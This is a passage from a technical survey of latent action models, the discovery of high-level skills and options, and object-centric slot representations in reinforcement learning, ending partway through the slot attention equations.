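In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues tested full neural networks on the Distracting Control Suite. In this benchmark, simulated bodies such as a running cheetah and a walking humanoid move in front of changing background videos while the camera shakes and the bodies change color. They recorded 5,000 expert trajectories for each of four tasks. They divided every score by that of a behavior-cloning policy trained on all the true actions in the same scenes, so a low score reflects poor latent actions and not just the difficulty of the visual distractions.

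LAPO, which had worked well in the Procgen games, did worse here than simpler methods, including behavior cloning on the few labeled trajectories alone. Nikulin and colleagues then built a modified version, LAOM, with four changes:

- The inverse model compares frames up to ten steps apart instead of only successive ones. This alone doubled the quality of the latent actions, as measured by a linear probe for the true actions.
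- The latent has 8,192 dimensions instead of 128, which brought a further 2.5-fold improvement.
- The forward model predicts features instead of pixels, so the latent doesn't have to account for every pixel of the background. On its own this made training unstable and slightly worsened the probe's results.
- Random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective stabilized the training and improved the latents further.

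Together, the changes improved the probe's results eightfold, but the agent's score at best doubled, which put it only slightly above behavior cloning on the same few labels. A probe can find the true action if it is anywhere among the 8,192 numbers, but a latent policy has to predict all of them, including the many that describe the background.

The usual procedure trains the latent action model first and uses labels only at the end, to fit the decoder. Nikulin and colleagues also used the labels while training LAOM, requiring it to predict the true action from the latent with a linear function wherever a label was available. With labels for about 2.5 percent of the data, the average score rose to 0.44, roughly four times the score without this early use of labels.

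Labels also made smaller latents practical. When the researchers reduced the latent from 8,192 to 64 dimensions, the version trained with labels lost 16 percent of its performance and the version trained without them lost 63 percent. This fits the PCA result. A small latent trained without labels keeps the largest changes, and training with labels pushes it to keep the changes caused by the agent instead.

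An inverse dynamics model like VPT's, trained only on the same labeled transitions, predicted actions less accurately than LAOM with labels when the test videos had new backgrounds, probably because it had seen fewer backgrounds in training. Nikulin and colleagues tuned every method, including the simpler ones, with information that someone with mostly unlabeled video would lack, such as the true actions for the whole dataset. The results therefore estimate each method's best performance, and performance in practice may be worse.

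The experiments also give evidence against quantization. Even without distractors, quantized latents were much worse than continuous ones, and a newer quantization method that avoids unused codes didn't help much. With distractors, removing quantization made almost no difference until the researchers added their other changes.

One possible reason is that these bodies have continuous controls, whereas the Procgen games have discrete ones. Nikulin and colleagues also suspect that a tight bottleneck can hurt when there are distractors, because the model can encode only some of the changes, and the background may explain more of the video than the action does. They saw no sign of the copying that quantization is supposed to prevent, and think copying is unlikely with high-dimensional images.

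### How much of the next frame leaks into the latent?

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, argue that the training objective inherently rewards some leakage from the next frame. They divide the state into a part s that the agent can affect and an exogenous part ξ that changes by itself. The forward model receives the current ξ in the first frame, but the next value, ξ′, appears only in the second. Information about ξ′ reduces the prediction error, and it can reach the forward model only through the latent action z.

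For the linear model, Lee and colleagues prove that no optimal solution has a latent z independent of ξ′. If one did, we could keep its forward model and change only the inverse model so that z also carried the part of ξ′ that the forward model can express. This would lower the error, so the original solution could not have been optimal.

The proof assumes that exogenous change varies in every direction of the observation space. A faint flicker in every pixel would satisfy this, but the two-number version of our screen doesn't, because the wind never changes the ball's column. If the ball moved more than the leaf in that version, a one-dimensional latent would encode the ball and leak nothing. Even when the assumption holds, the leak could be negligible, as with a faint flicker. In Lee and colleagues' linear simulations, more frequent exogenous changes led to latents with more exogenous information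 and less information about the action.

They then tested LAPA, the robot method that uses quantized latent actions, on recordings of a robot arm. A companion dataset shows the same movements with a different, simulated robot in place of the original. They gave the inverse model a current frame with the original robot and a next frame with the substitute. The forward model then predicted the next frame from the resulting latent and the current frame. The robot in the prediction looked more like the substitute than the original. If the latent had carried only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot in its new position.

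They measured the effect with peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of image similarity on which a drop of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the squared error. Compared with the true next frame, the prediction scored 7.3 dB lower than an ordinary prediction, or roughly five times the squared error. Compared with the substitute frame, it scored only 1.9 dB lower than an ordinary prediction of substitute-robot video. That second baseline is 1.4 dB lower than the first, so the prediction was about 4 dB closer to the substitute frame than to the true one.

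This is good evidence that the latent contains information about the robot's appearance, which is not part of the action. It is weaker evidence that the latent holds a copy of the next frame, because the inverse model received two frames showing different robots. Even a latent that encoded only the difference between the frames would include the change of robot.

Garrido and colleagues tested for copying differently, by inserting artificial scene cuts into videos. Their models' prediction error rose sharply at the cuts. If the latent had held the whole next frame, the forward model could have predicted the new scene as easily as the old one.

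The two results are compatible. Replacing a robot changes only part of the picture, and a latent may have enough capacity to encode that change but not an entirely new scene. The models also differ in that LAPA learns quantized latents by predicting pixels, while Garrido and colleagues' models learn continuous latents by predicting the features of a frozen network. A latent's failure at scene cuts is evidence that it does not copy the whole frame, but the latent could still encode the leaf.

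### When does a code keep its meaning?

Even with no leaf on the screen, a model can predict every frame correctly with codes that change their meaning from place to place. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, works out conditions under which this can't happen. The analysis covers discrete actions in a world where the present state and the action fully determine the next state. It sets three requirements for a good code:

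- **Determinism:** the same action in the same state always receives the same code.
- **Disentanglement:** the code depends on the action and not on the state.
- **Informativeness:** two different actions never share a code.

Lachapelle illustrates the second requirement with a robot that can move left or right. In one state, code 1 means left and code 2 means right, while in another the meanings are reversed. The forward model can still predict perfectly because it takes the state as input, but a decoder would need the state too, as with the remainder code.

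The training objective in the theorem adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

L = prediction error + β · H,

where H is the entropy of the inverse model's probabilities over the codes, a measure of how uncertain it is. H is zero when the inverse model gives one code a probability of 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data, at least as many codes as actions, and networks whose outputs vary continuously with the frames. Under these conditions, every best solution meets all three requirements if four further assumptions hold.

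| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A small change in the state changes an action's result only slightly. | An action's code can jump between nearby states. |
| In every state, different actions have different results. | Two actions can look the same, as when the ball is pressed against the edge. |
| The states in which the demonstrator takes a given action form one connected region. | An action can have different codes in separate regions. |
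| The regions for any two actions meet somewhere. | Two actions can share a code, because the forward model can tell them apart by the state. |

The first two assumptions are enough for determinism. Adding the third gives disentanglement, and adding the fourth gives informativeness.

The third assumption ensures that each action keeps the same code throughout its region. At the best solution, the probability of each code is either 0 or 1, and because it is continuous, it can't change from one to the other within a connected region without passing through the values in between. The fourth assumption prevents two actions from sharing a code. If they did, the forward model would receive the same input for both actions in a state where their regions meet, but would have to predict two different results, so its error could not be zero.

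This argument doesn't apply to the remainder code because our screen has only whole columns, which are separate points. If the ball could stop anywhere between columns, the code for "right" would have to switch at some position, and a continuous inverse model with zero entropy could not make that switch.

The theorem also doesn't cover the leaf, since the player's action doesn't determine where the leaf goes. We could include it by treating each combination of a player's move and a gust as a single action. Away from the edges, nine codes could then identify the nine combinations, but they wouldn't indicate which part of each combination was the player's.

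Lachapelle presents the theorem as an explanation of why discrete codes do well in practice. It supports this only indirectly, because it applies to an inverse model whose probabilities vary smoothly, while vector quantization jumps from one code to another. Lachapelle conjectures that, because of these jumps, quantized models can still learn codes whose meaning changes between states.

A small codebook seems to suit a short list of actions in scenes where little else changes, which would explain the mixed results for continuous latents. LAPO did worse without quantization on Procgen, which has a short list of discrete actions. Continuous latents did better in Nikulin and colleagues' tests, where the bodies have continuous controls, and on the internet videos that Garrido and colleagues used, which have no fixed list of actions. Continuous latents can represent richer actions, but they can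 also encode more exogenous change, so the model needs another way to pick out what the agent did.

### Learning from demonstrators who behave differently

Knowing who made each recording can sometimes help distinguish changes caused by a person's actions from changes that happen on their own. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The set may be broken, or someone off screen may be using a remote control. If the channel changes equally often no matter who is watching, a broken set is the natural explanation. If the pattern varies with the viewer, and viewers can affect the set only through the remote, the viewers must be causing at least some of the changes.

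The same idea can help show whether the players control the ball or the leaf. Suppose one player usually moves right and another usually moves left, while the wind is the same for both. The ball's movements will differ between the two players' recordings but the leaf's won't, which suggests that the players control the ball.

Schur writes the distribution of next observations for each demonstrator d as

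p(o′ | o, d) = Σₐ π_d(a | o) p(o′ | o, a).

Each demonstrator has a separate policy π_d, but each action has the same effects, p(o′ | o, a), for all of them. With only one demonstrator, many combinations of policy and effects produce the same data. With several, Schur selects the combination in which the effects of the actions are least spread out, measured by the volume they span. If the demonstrators differ enough, this recovers the true policies and effects, up to a renaming of the actions.

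Schur's condition is demanding. With two actions, it requires that in every state one demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the second. To see why, suppose that the controls always work, and that one player goes right 80 percent of the time and left 20 percent, while a second player does the opposite. The recordings would look the same if the first player always pressed right, the second always pressed left, and each button moved them the wrong way one time in five. The effects are closer together in the second explanation, so the method would wrongly choose it. With three actions, the condition is looser, but for every action there must still be at least one demonstrator who never takes it.

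The demonstrators must affect the next observation only through their actions, and the number of actions must be known in advance. People who upload videos also differ in their cameras, rooms and bodies, which could easily break the first condition. As in Lachapelle's theorem, continuity helps keep the names of the actions the same from state to state, and a few labels can then supply the real names. Schur's guarantees assume unlimited data, and the paper's training objective for neural networks only approximates the method in the proofs.

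### Remedies and their measured effects

Most practical remedies either reduce the exogenous change that the model sees or give it a reason to ignore that change. Lee and colleagues show that the average size of the exogenous change is the product of two factors:

E‖e‖² = P(ξ′ ≠ ξ) × E[ ‖h(s′, ξ′) − h(s′, ξ)‖² given ξ′ ≠ ξ ],

where h turns the state into an observation. The first factor is how often the exogenous state changes. The second is how strongly the observation responds when it does. An engineer can't stop the wind in a recorded video, but can choose image features that respond less to it. If the features reduced the leaf's displacement to a quarter, its variance would fall from 4 to 0.25. The ball's variance would still be 1, so a one-dimensional latent would now encode the ball.

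DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, often provides features of this kind. In Lee and colleagues' robot tests, a latent action model trained on DINOv2 features focused on the parts of the picture that mattered for handling objects, while one trained on pixels often focused on the background.

Training on paired recordings encourages the model to ignore exogenous change. The recordings show the same action under different exogenous conditions, for example from two cameras. The inverse model infers a latent from one recording, and the forward model has to use it to predict the other. In our screen example, the two recordings would have the same moves by the player but different gusts. If the latent encodes the leaf's move in the first recording, it doesn't help predict the leaf in the second, so the loss is 5, the full variance of both objects. Encoding the ball's move reduces the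 loss to 4, so training favors the ball even though the leaf moves more.

A third approach trains the latent to predict something that exogenous change hardly affects, most obviously the true actions. Zhang and colleagues found that action labels for 1 percent of the data were enough in their linear simulations, even when other agents caused most of the change. Their proof that labels remove the exogenous change covers only an artificial limit in which the labels dominate training, and it requires the agent's effects to be separate from everything else.

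Optical flow is another possible target and needs no action labels, because existing networks can estimate it from video. It can help with changes in color or lighting, but it would not solve the leaf problem, because the leaf's motion is part of the flow.

Lee and colleagues first tried paired recordings and action labels on a small grid in which a square follows a fixed path while the bottom row flickers at random. The present frame always reveals the square's next move, so encoding that move does little to help the plain model. As the flicker became stronger, the plain model's quantized latents encoded more of it. Both remedies kept the flicker largely out of the latents, although changes in this world don't simply add up, as the linear theory assumes they do.

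They also tested the remedies on two larger datasets. The first column of the table shows how well a linear probe recovered the robot arm's change of position from the latent, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The second column gives results from repeating the swap test. It shows how much closer the prediction was to the substitute frame than to the true one, so negative values are better. The third column gives the agent's score on a cheetah-running task with drifting colors and camera angles.

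| Training | Error in arm position | Preference for swapped frame (dB) | Cheetah score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain latent action model | 0.419 | +0.69 | 0.05 |
| With paired recordings | 0.359 | −3.18 | 0.16 |
| With noise-robust features | 0.315 | −3.36 | 0.15 |
| With action labels | 0.120 | −3.95 | 0.15 |
| With optical flow | not tested | not tested | 0.18 |

All of the remedies helped. Action labels led to by far the lowest error in arm position, unsurprisingly, because they trained the latents to predict the same actions the probe tests. On the cheetah task, the remedies roughly tripled the plain model's score, but scores varied too much between runs to rank the remedies, and even the best score was low. The robot results cover only the arm's position. Lee and colleagues left out its rotation and the opening and closing of its gripper because none of the models predicted these better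 than the average guess.

Nikulin and colleagues trained a separate decoder to rebuild frames from LAOM's internal features. It recovered the background videos quite well, even when LAOM had been trained with labels. By contrast, an inverse model trained only to predict true actions discarded the backgrounds and the body's color and kept what mattered for control. Labels can therefore improve LAOM's latent actions while the rest of the model still represents the background.

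The other limit appears when the video shows different bodies, as most internet video would. Nikulin and colleagues trained LAOM on three of their four simulated bodies and used labels only from the fourth. Using the labels during training again improved the results considerably, but the final agent was no better than one that learned only from the fourth body's labeled recordings.

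## How can single steps be grouped into high-level actions?

A latent action covers only about as much as one button press. A high-level action is a stretch of several steps that an agent treats as one unit, such as "go through the door". People describe behavior in these longer units, and an agent that plans fifty steps ahead would also find it easier to choose among them than among single presses. To learn high-level actions from recordings, a method has to find where each one starts and ends, because nobody has marked the boundaries.

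### Options

The standard way to define a high-level action in reinforcement learning is as an option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999 in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy that picks the action at each step, and a stopping rule β(s), which gives the probability of stopping in state s. For the ball on the small screen, the option "go to the right edge" can start in any column except the last. Its policy always picks "right", and β is 1 at the edge and 0 everywhere else. An ordinary action is also an option, one that stops after one step.

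A world model can also take a state and an option and predict where the option will end and how long it will take, so a planner can use the option without simulating each step in between.

*Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) points out that the definition leaves open where options come from. A recording of ten steps can be cut at any of nine places, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to divide it. The methods below differ in their criteria for good units and in the data they need. Some start with only transitions, some need recorded actions, and some need an agent that can act for itself.

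### Doorways in the transition graph

An agent moves around two rooms with three positions each, numbered 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. It can move between any two positions in the same room, but the only way into the other room is through a doorway between positions 3 and 4. If we draw each state as a point and each possible transition as a line, we get two triangles joined by one line. Positions 3 and 4 are bottleneck states, because every route between the rooms passes through them. An option that leads to the doorway is useful for any task that involves both rooms.

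With six states we can see the doorway, but a larger graph requires a calculation. The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A, where D lists each state's number of neighbors on its diagonal and A has a 1 for every connected pair. If we assign a number v(s) to each state, then

vᵀLv = Σ (v(s) − v(s′))²,

where the sum runs over the edges. This quantity is small when neighbors have similar numbers. It is zero if all states have the same number, which gives the first eigenvector. The second eigenvector makes it as small as possible among assignments of a fixed length whose numbers sum to zero. Some numbers must then be positive and others negative, and the change of sign costs least where few edges cross it. For the two triangles, the second eigenvector is proportional to

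(1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1),

with an eigenvalue of 0.44. The sign changes between positions 3 and 4, which is where the doorway is.

*A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) turned such eigenvectors into options, now known as eigenoptions. The agent receives an artificial reward of v(s′) − v(s) for each step. Starting from position 5, it earns 0.44 for moving to 4, 1.12 for passing through the doorway to 3, and 0.44 for moving on to 1. It can gain nothing more there, so the option stops. Reversing the signs of v gives an option that goes the other way. An eigenoption therefore carries the agent through the doorway to the far side, with its boundaries at the ends of the rooms.

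In one experiment, an agent started in the bottom left corner of a grid and received a reward only on reaching the top right corner. It learned which single actions to take while exploring by choosing at random among single actions and eigenoptions. Averaged over 100 trials, the eigenoptions improved performance in most settings. The exceptions were settings where the agent had only a few eigenoptions, perhaps because these kept returning it to the same few places. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that some options of this kind make planning more efficient but don't help exploration.

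The main weakness is that the agent must know the graph before it can compute options from it. For example, it can't find a doorway until it has been on both sides. Covering eigenoptions, which *Deep Laplacian-based Options* builds on, address this by alternating between exploring and computing new options. According to the paper, covering eigenoptions speed up learning even when the effort of finding them is included.

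Exogenous change is another problem. The eigenvectors depend only on which states follow which, so we could compute them from the ball-and-leaf video without a record of actions. But if the leaf drifts more slowly than the ball moves, and we weight each edge by how often the transition occurs, the second eigenvector will order the states by the leaf's column. The agent's reward would then depend on the leaf, which it can't influence. Latent action models have a similar problem, except that they capture the largest change rather than the slowest.

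### Skills with distinguishable outcomes

An agent that can act may instead try out behaviors and keep those with results that differ from one another. Researchers usually call these behaviors skills. These methods need no reward, but they need interaction with the environment, so they can't learn from recorded video alone.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a method called DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill number z at random and follows the policy π(a | s, z) until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses z. The agent's reward is

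r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z),

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the chance of drawing that skill. With six equally likely skills, a state that reveals nothing about the skill earns 0, and a state that reveals it with certainty earns ln 6, or about 1.8. Maximizing this reward increases the mutual information between skills and states, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. Training also favors random behavior. A skill that acts randomly stays recognizable only if it keeps well away from the others, so this pushes the skills apart.

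On the ball-and-leaf screen, such an agent could distinguish the changes it causes from those the wind causes, which wasn't possible from the video alone. The agent draws z at random and z doesn't affect the wind, so the leaf's column carries no information about the skill, and the agent earns a reward only for changes it can cause.

DIAYN learned recognizable behaviors on simulated bodies. A cheetah learned to run forward and backward, flip and fall over. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, although none of its skills walked in a straight line. For these two bodies and a one-legged hopper, Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill that already earned the most reward on a standard task and trained it further on that reward. The pretrained skill improved faster than a policy trained from scratch. However, they didn't count the steps spent finding the skills, reasoning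 that this practice may take little effort or may serve many tasks.

Mutual information measures whether outcomes differ, but not by how much. Suppose the ball has two skills, one that keeps it in column 5 and one that keeps it in column 6. The discriminator can identify both with certainty, so apart from the preference for random behavior, they get as much reward as two skills that take the ball to opposite edges. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that this is why methods that maximize mutual information often settle on simple behaviors that cover little ground.

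METRA rewards distance instead. A network φ maps each state to a latent vector, and z is now a direction in this latent space. The reward for one step is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for states one step apart.

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the distance traveled in direction z. The constraint prevents φ from inflating this distance by requiring that two states be no farther apart in the latent space than the number of steps between them. If φ is the ball's column and the ball starts in column 5, the skill z = +1 earns 5 if the ball moves to column 10 and nothing if it stays in column 5. Measuring distance in steps also makes sense for camera images, where pixel differences are a poor measure of how far apart two situations are.

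Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using camera images, in which colored floors indicated the robot's location. They then trained a second policy to choose among the finished skills on five tasks, and METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results. The policy trained with METRA could also head from its current state s toward a goal state g without more training, by picking the direction from φ(s) to φ(g).

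METRA poorly represents changes that are hard to undo. Falling off a ledge takes one step and climbing back may take fifty, but the latent distance is the same in both directions, so it can't exceed one, the number of steps in the fall. More importantly for finding the boundaries between actions, both methods keep one skill for a whole practice episode, so they learn what a skill does but not when it should stop.

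### Cutting recordings into reusable segments

Other methods learn from recordings that include states and actions but not rewards or the boundaries between segments. In *CompILE*, Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018) train an encoder to choose the first boundary in a recording and summarize the segment before it as a code z. The encoder then masks out this segment and repeats these steps on the rest. A policy π(a | s, z) learns to reproduce each segment's actions from the states and the segment's code.

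Training a model only to reproduce recordings accurately doesn't determine where to divide them into segments. The model could make every step its own segment, with one code per action, or treat each recording as a single segment with its own code. Both solutions reproduce the data perfectly, but neither produces high-level actions that can be reused in a new task.

CompILE discourages both with a prior on segment length. The probability of a length n is proportional to λⁿ/n!, which is highest near λ and low for very short or very long segments. The designer has to choose λ and the maximum number of segments in advance. Kipf and colleagues report that the model found the correct boundaries in a grid world and in a continuous control task, and that an agent using its segments could learn from rare rewards. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) notes that these segments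 aren't quite options, because CompILE's model draws each segment's duration when the segment starts, whereas an option's stopping rule checks the state at every step.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, choose the boundaries by how much they shorten the description of the data. Their method, LOVE, minimizes the average code length

n × H(z),

where n is the average number of segments per recording and H(z) is the entropy of the codes, which is the average number of bits needed to name one. The segments must also still reproduce the actions well.

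Suppose every recording shows the ball making three runs, and each run is equally likely to be four steps left or four steps right. With one code per step, a recording takes 12 bits, one for each step. With one code per run, it takes only 3 bits. But one code per recording also takes 3 bits, because there are 2³ = 8 possible recordings. The last two solutions differ in the description length of the units themselves, since two runs of four steps are simpler to describe than eight recordings of twelve steps. LOVE does not include this length in its calculation. It allows only a limited number of codes, and Jiang and colleagues also rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024), which adopts the same idea, also approximates the full description length by limiting the number of skills.

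Jiang and colleagues first tested the objective on short videos without actions, made of three-frame blocks, each yellow, blue or green. VTA, a similar model trained only for likelihood, fit the frames about as well as LOVE but often put boundaries inside the blocks or merged several blocks. LOVE's F1 score for boundaries (1 is a perfect match) was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for VTA.

They then gave LOVE 2,000 demonstrations from a grid world in which an agent picks up three objects in a given order. Each natural unit consists of going to an object and picking it up. LOVE recovered the boundaries between these units with an F1 score of 0.92. VTA and DDO, another likelihood method, both scored 0.32 because they put a boundary after almost every step. Forcing their segments to last at least three steps during training, as LOVE also does, raised their scores only to 0.36 and 0.35.

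The segments also helped with new tasks. When the agent had to collect five objects and received a reward only at the end, LOVE was the only method that learned the task. When the agent received a reward for each object, DDO with the minimum length also succeeded, but it took over eight times as many steps. In a three-dimensional version with camera images, LOVE again learned much faster than the others.

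The demonstrations suited LOVE because they were near-optimal solutions to closely related tasks. Jiang and colleagues caution that in messier data, it may learn noisy or unhelpful behaviors as skills. LOVE also needs recorded actions to learn the policies, so ordinary video would first need action labels, perhaps latent ones.

### Units inside a sequence model

A network trained only to predict the next action might also learn to represent high-level actions that span many steps. If a person has walked toward a door for ten steps, guessing that they want to go through it makes the next step easier to predict. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, with models trained on recordings of agents that visited colored locations in a certain order. One set of recordings came from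 a grid world and the other from a simulated four-legged ant. Both included actions but no rewards or subgoals.

In the grid world, a linear probe could read the agent's current subgoal from the model's activations. The researchers then froze the model and added a second network, the metacontroller, that changes these activations partway through the layers. At each step it proposes a new code z̃ and blends it with the previous one:

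zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.

The old code stays in use when β is 0, and the new one replaces it when β is 1. Training rewards accurate prediction of the recorded actions and penalizes the information in the codes, as the noise bottleneck does for latent actions. The metacontroller receives the whole recording during training, so it can use later steps to infer what the agent is trying to do.

No term in the objective penalized switching, yet β stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to near 1 when the subgoal changed. For the ant, the resulting boundaries matched the true ones almost perfectly. This required freezing the model. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again, leaving each recording as a single segment, as can also happen with likelihood methods.

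To test the units on new tasks, they replaced the part that sees the future with a policy that chooses a new code whenever β signals a switch. The tasks had longer sequences of subgoals in new orders, with a reward only after the whole sequence. Random variation in single actions succeeded about once in a million attempts, too rarely for GRPO, a common method for fine-tuning language models, to learn anything. The policy that chose codes reached a high success rate. CompILE, the jointly trained version and a version that switched at every step all failed within a million episodes. The version that switched at every step succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve, which suggests that longer units also make it easier to work out which choices led to the reward.

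This is strong evidence of faster learning in these two environments. But the researchers built the tasks out of subgoals, so there were clear units to find. They caution that the large advantage may depend on this controlled setting. They didn't test the method on language models or on video without actions.

### Planning and acting at several time scales

A world model that predicts one step at a time needs fifty predictions for a fifty-step plan, and the errors in each prediction carry over to the next. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second model that predicts across longer stretches. An encoder compresses the recorded actions in each stretch into a short vector, called a macro-action, and the second model uses it to predict the latent state at the end of the stretch. The planner then makes fewer predictions and searches over fewer numbers. The stretches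 can vary in length, and both advantages hold even if the stretches don't match actions a person would recognize.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and Rabbat, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. The top level plans toward the final goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the level below. In a maze that a simulated ant must cross using camera images, planning with three levels raised the success rate from 18 to 73 percent and took less computation. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) instead uses one latent space for both single steps and subgoals. A penalty similar to METRA's constraint keeps each single step short in this space, so that distance reflects time. The planner can then predict the result of a whole subgoal with one run of the model.

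These world models depend on known actions, but the robot system *FreshVLA* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) learns latent actions from video without them, at two time scales. It divides each 36-frame clip into six intervals of about equal length. A coarse latent summarizes how the image features change over each interval, such as when an arm carries a bowl across a table. A fine latent captures what the coarse one misses at each step, such as a small correction of the grip. A frequency term added to the training error pushes the coarse latent to follow the slow part of the motion. A robot policy then learns to predict these latents together with real robot actions from labeled demonstrations.

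The table shows success rates in percent on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks with language instructions. LIBERO-Long contains its longest tasks.

| Latent actions | All LIBERO tasks | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| One time scale, continuous | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| Two time scales, continuous | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| Two time scales, continuous, no frequency term | 96.5 | 93.0 |
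| One time scale, quantized | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| Two time scales, quantized | 88.1 | 72.3 |

Continuous latent actions at one time scale did not improve average performance over using none. Performance on long tasks improved only when two time scales and the frequency term were used together. Quantization made the two-scale version much worse. On four tasks with a real robot arm, FreshVLA succeeded 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for π0.5, an established robot policy.

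FreshVLA spaces the boundaries evenly rather than discovering them, and the designer sets the number of intervals. With three intervals instead of six, the success rate on LIBERO-Long fell to 90 percent, lower than without any latent actions.

### When do high-level actions speed up learning?

Researchers judge high-level actions by whether their boundaries look right and by whether they help with later tasks. A method can do well on the second measure but poorly on the first. In Jiang and colleagues' grid world, DDO with a minimum segment length learned the three-object tasks about as fast as LOVE, even though most of its boundaries were wrong. Its skills moved toward objects and stopped at seemingly random places, but this still helped the agent explore. The two methods performed differently only on the harder five-object tasks.

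| Method | What makes a good high-level action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenoptions | It takes the agent far along a main direction of the transition graph. | Faster learning in most grid-world settings |
| DIAYN | Its states reveal which skill is running. | Recognizable behaviors; faster learning if practice without rewards is free |
| METRA | It leads to states many steps away. | Wide coverage and good results on later tasks |
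| CompILE | It reproduces a segment of typical length. | Correct boundaries and learning from rare rewards, but failure in Kobayashi and colleagues' tests |
| LOVE | It recurs often enough to shorten the description of the data. | Correct boundaries and faster learning |
| Metacontroller | One code predicts many actions in a row. | Correct boundaries and much faster learning on tasks built from subgoals |
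| H-JEPA | It lets the model predict and plan farther ahead. | More successful plans with less computation |
| FreshVLA | It captures slow change over a fixed interval. | Higher success rates; no discovered boundaries |

High-level actions can also slow learning down, because they add to the choices at every step. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, analyze this for deterministic tasks with a single reward at the goal. They estimate the difficulty of learning from experience as

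J = |A| × d,

where |A| is the number of available actions, including skills, and d is the average length of the shortest solution, counting each skill as one action.

Suppose the agent has three actions and needs 20 steps to reach the goal, so J = 3 × 20 = 60. If adding two skills shortens the solution to four choices, J falls to 5 × 4 = 20. Assuming only one sequence of choices reaches the goal in each case, the chance of finding it at random rises from about 1 in 3.5 billion to 1 in 625. If the skills shorten the solution only to 15 choices, J rises to 5 × 15 = 75, and a random search is about nine times less likely to succeed than without them.

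Skills can shorten solutions more when the solutions are more repetitive. Li and colleagues measure this with a ratio, roughly the number of bits needed to identify a solution divided by the number needed to spell it out action by action. For the ball's three runs of four steps, the ratio is 3/12. For solutions that look like random sequences, it is close to 1 because there is little to compress. They prove that in some environments every set of macroactions (fixed sequences of actions) makes learning harder. They also find that skills help more with exploration than with learning from experience the agent already has.

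They tested the prediction on two grid worlds, a sliding puzzle and a small Rubik's cube, with 31 sets of macroactions for each. Even the best set helped less when the solutions were less compressible. Skills discovered by LOVE showed the same pattern, although they can respond to the state, unlike macroactions. The clearest gains come from tasks with highly repetitive solutions, such as collecting objects or visiting colored locations, so these results may overstate how much the same methods would help elsewhere.

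## How can objects be found within a state?

A high-level action groups successive steps into one unit, and an object similarly groups parts of a frame. For example, the ball's pixels form one group and the leaf's form another. Without object labels, a learner has to work out these groups from the images and how they change.

### One vector for the whole scene

Many world models compress each frame into a single vector. Suppose the small screen is ten columns wide, so the ball and the leaf have 10 × 10 = 100 joint positions, and the training video never shows the ball in column 3 with the leaf in column 8. A single vector could store the two columns in separate entries, but training doesn't require this. The encoder may instead use an unrelated pattern for each combination, which would make its output for the missing one unreliable. The problem grows quickly with the number of objects, since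 ten objects have 10¹⁰ joint positions but only 100 pairings of one object with one column.

A slot representation uses several vectors, called slots, each meant to hold one object. The same network processes every slot. If it was trained on the ball in column 3 and the leaf in column 8 in separate states, it can handle a new state containing both, at least while the two don't interact.

*Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019) compares using one vector per object with using one vector for the whole scene, in a grid world where an agent pushes colored blocks. The blocks have about 6.4 million possible arrangements, and the 100,000 training steps could cover at most 1.6 percent of them. The model, C-SWM, predicted ten steps ahead, and a prediction was counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than to any of a set of other states.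 With one vector per block, the model was correct 99.9 percent of the time. A version with one vector for the whole scene was correct 24.1 percent of the time, although that figure varied a lot between runs.

*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) points to another weakness of single vectors: small objects and moving backgrounds can hurt an agent that relies on such vectors.

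### Slot attention, step by step

The most widely used way to fill the slots comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An image network first turns the picture into N feature vectors xᵢ, each describing one patch and its position. The K slots sⱼ start as random draws from a single distribution with a learned mean and spread. The module then repeats the following update, three times in the original experiments:

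Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

uⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

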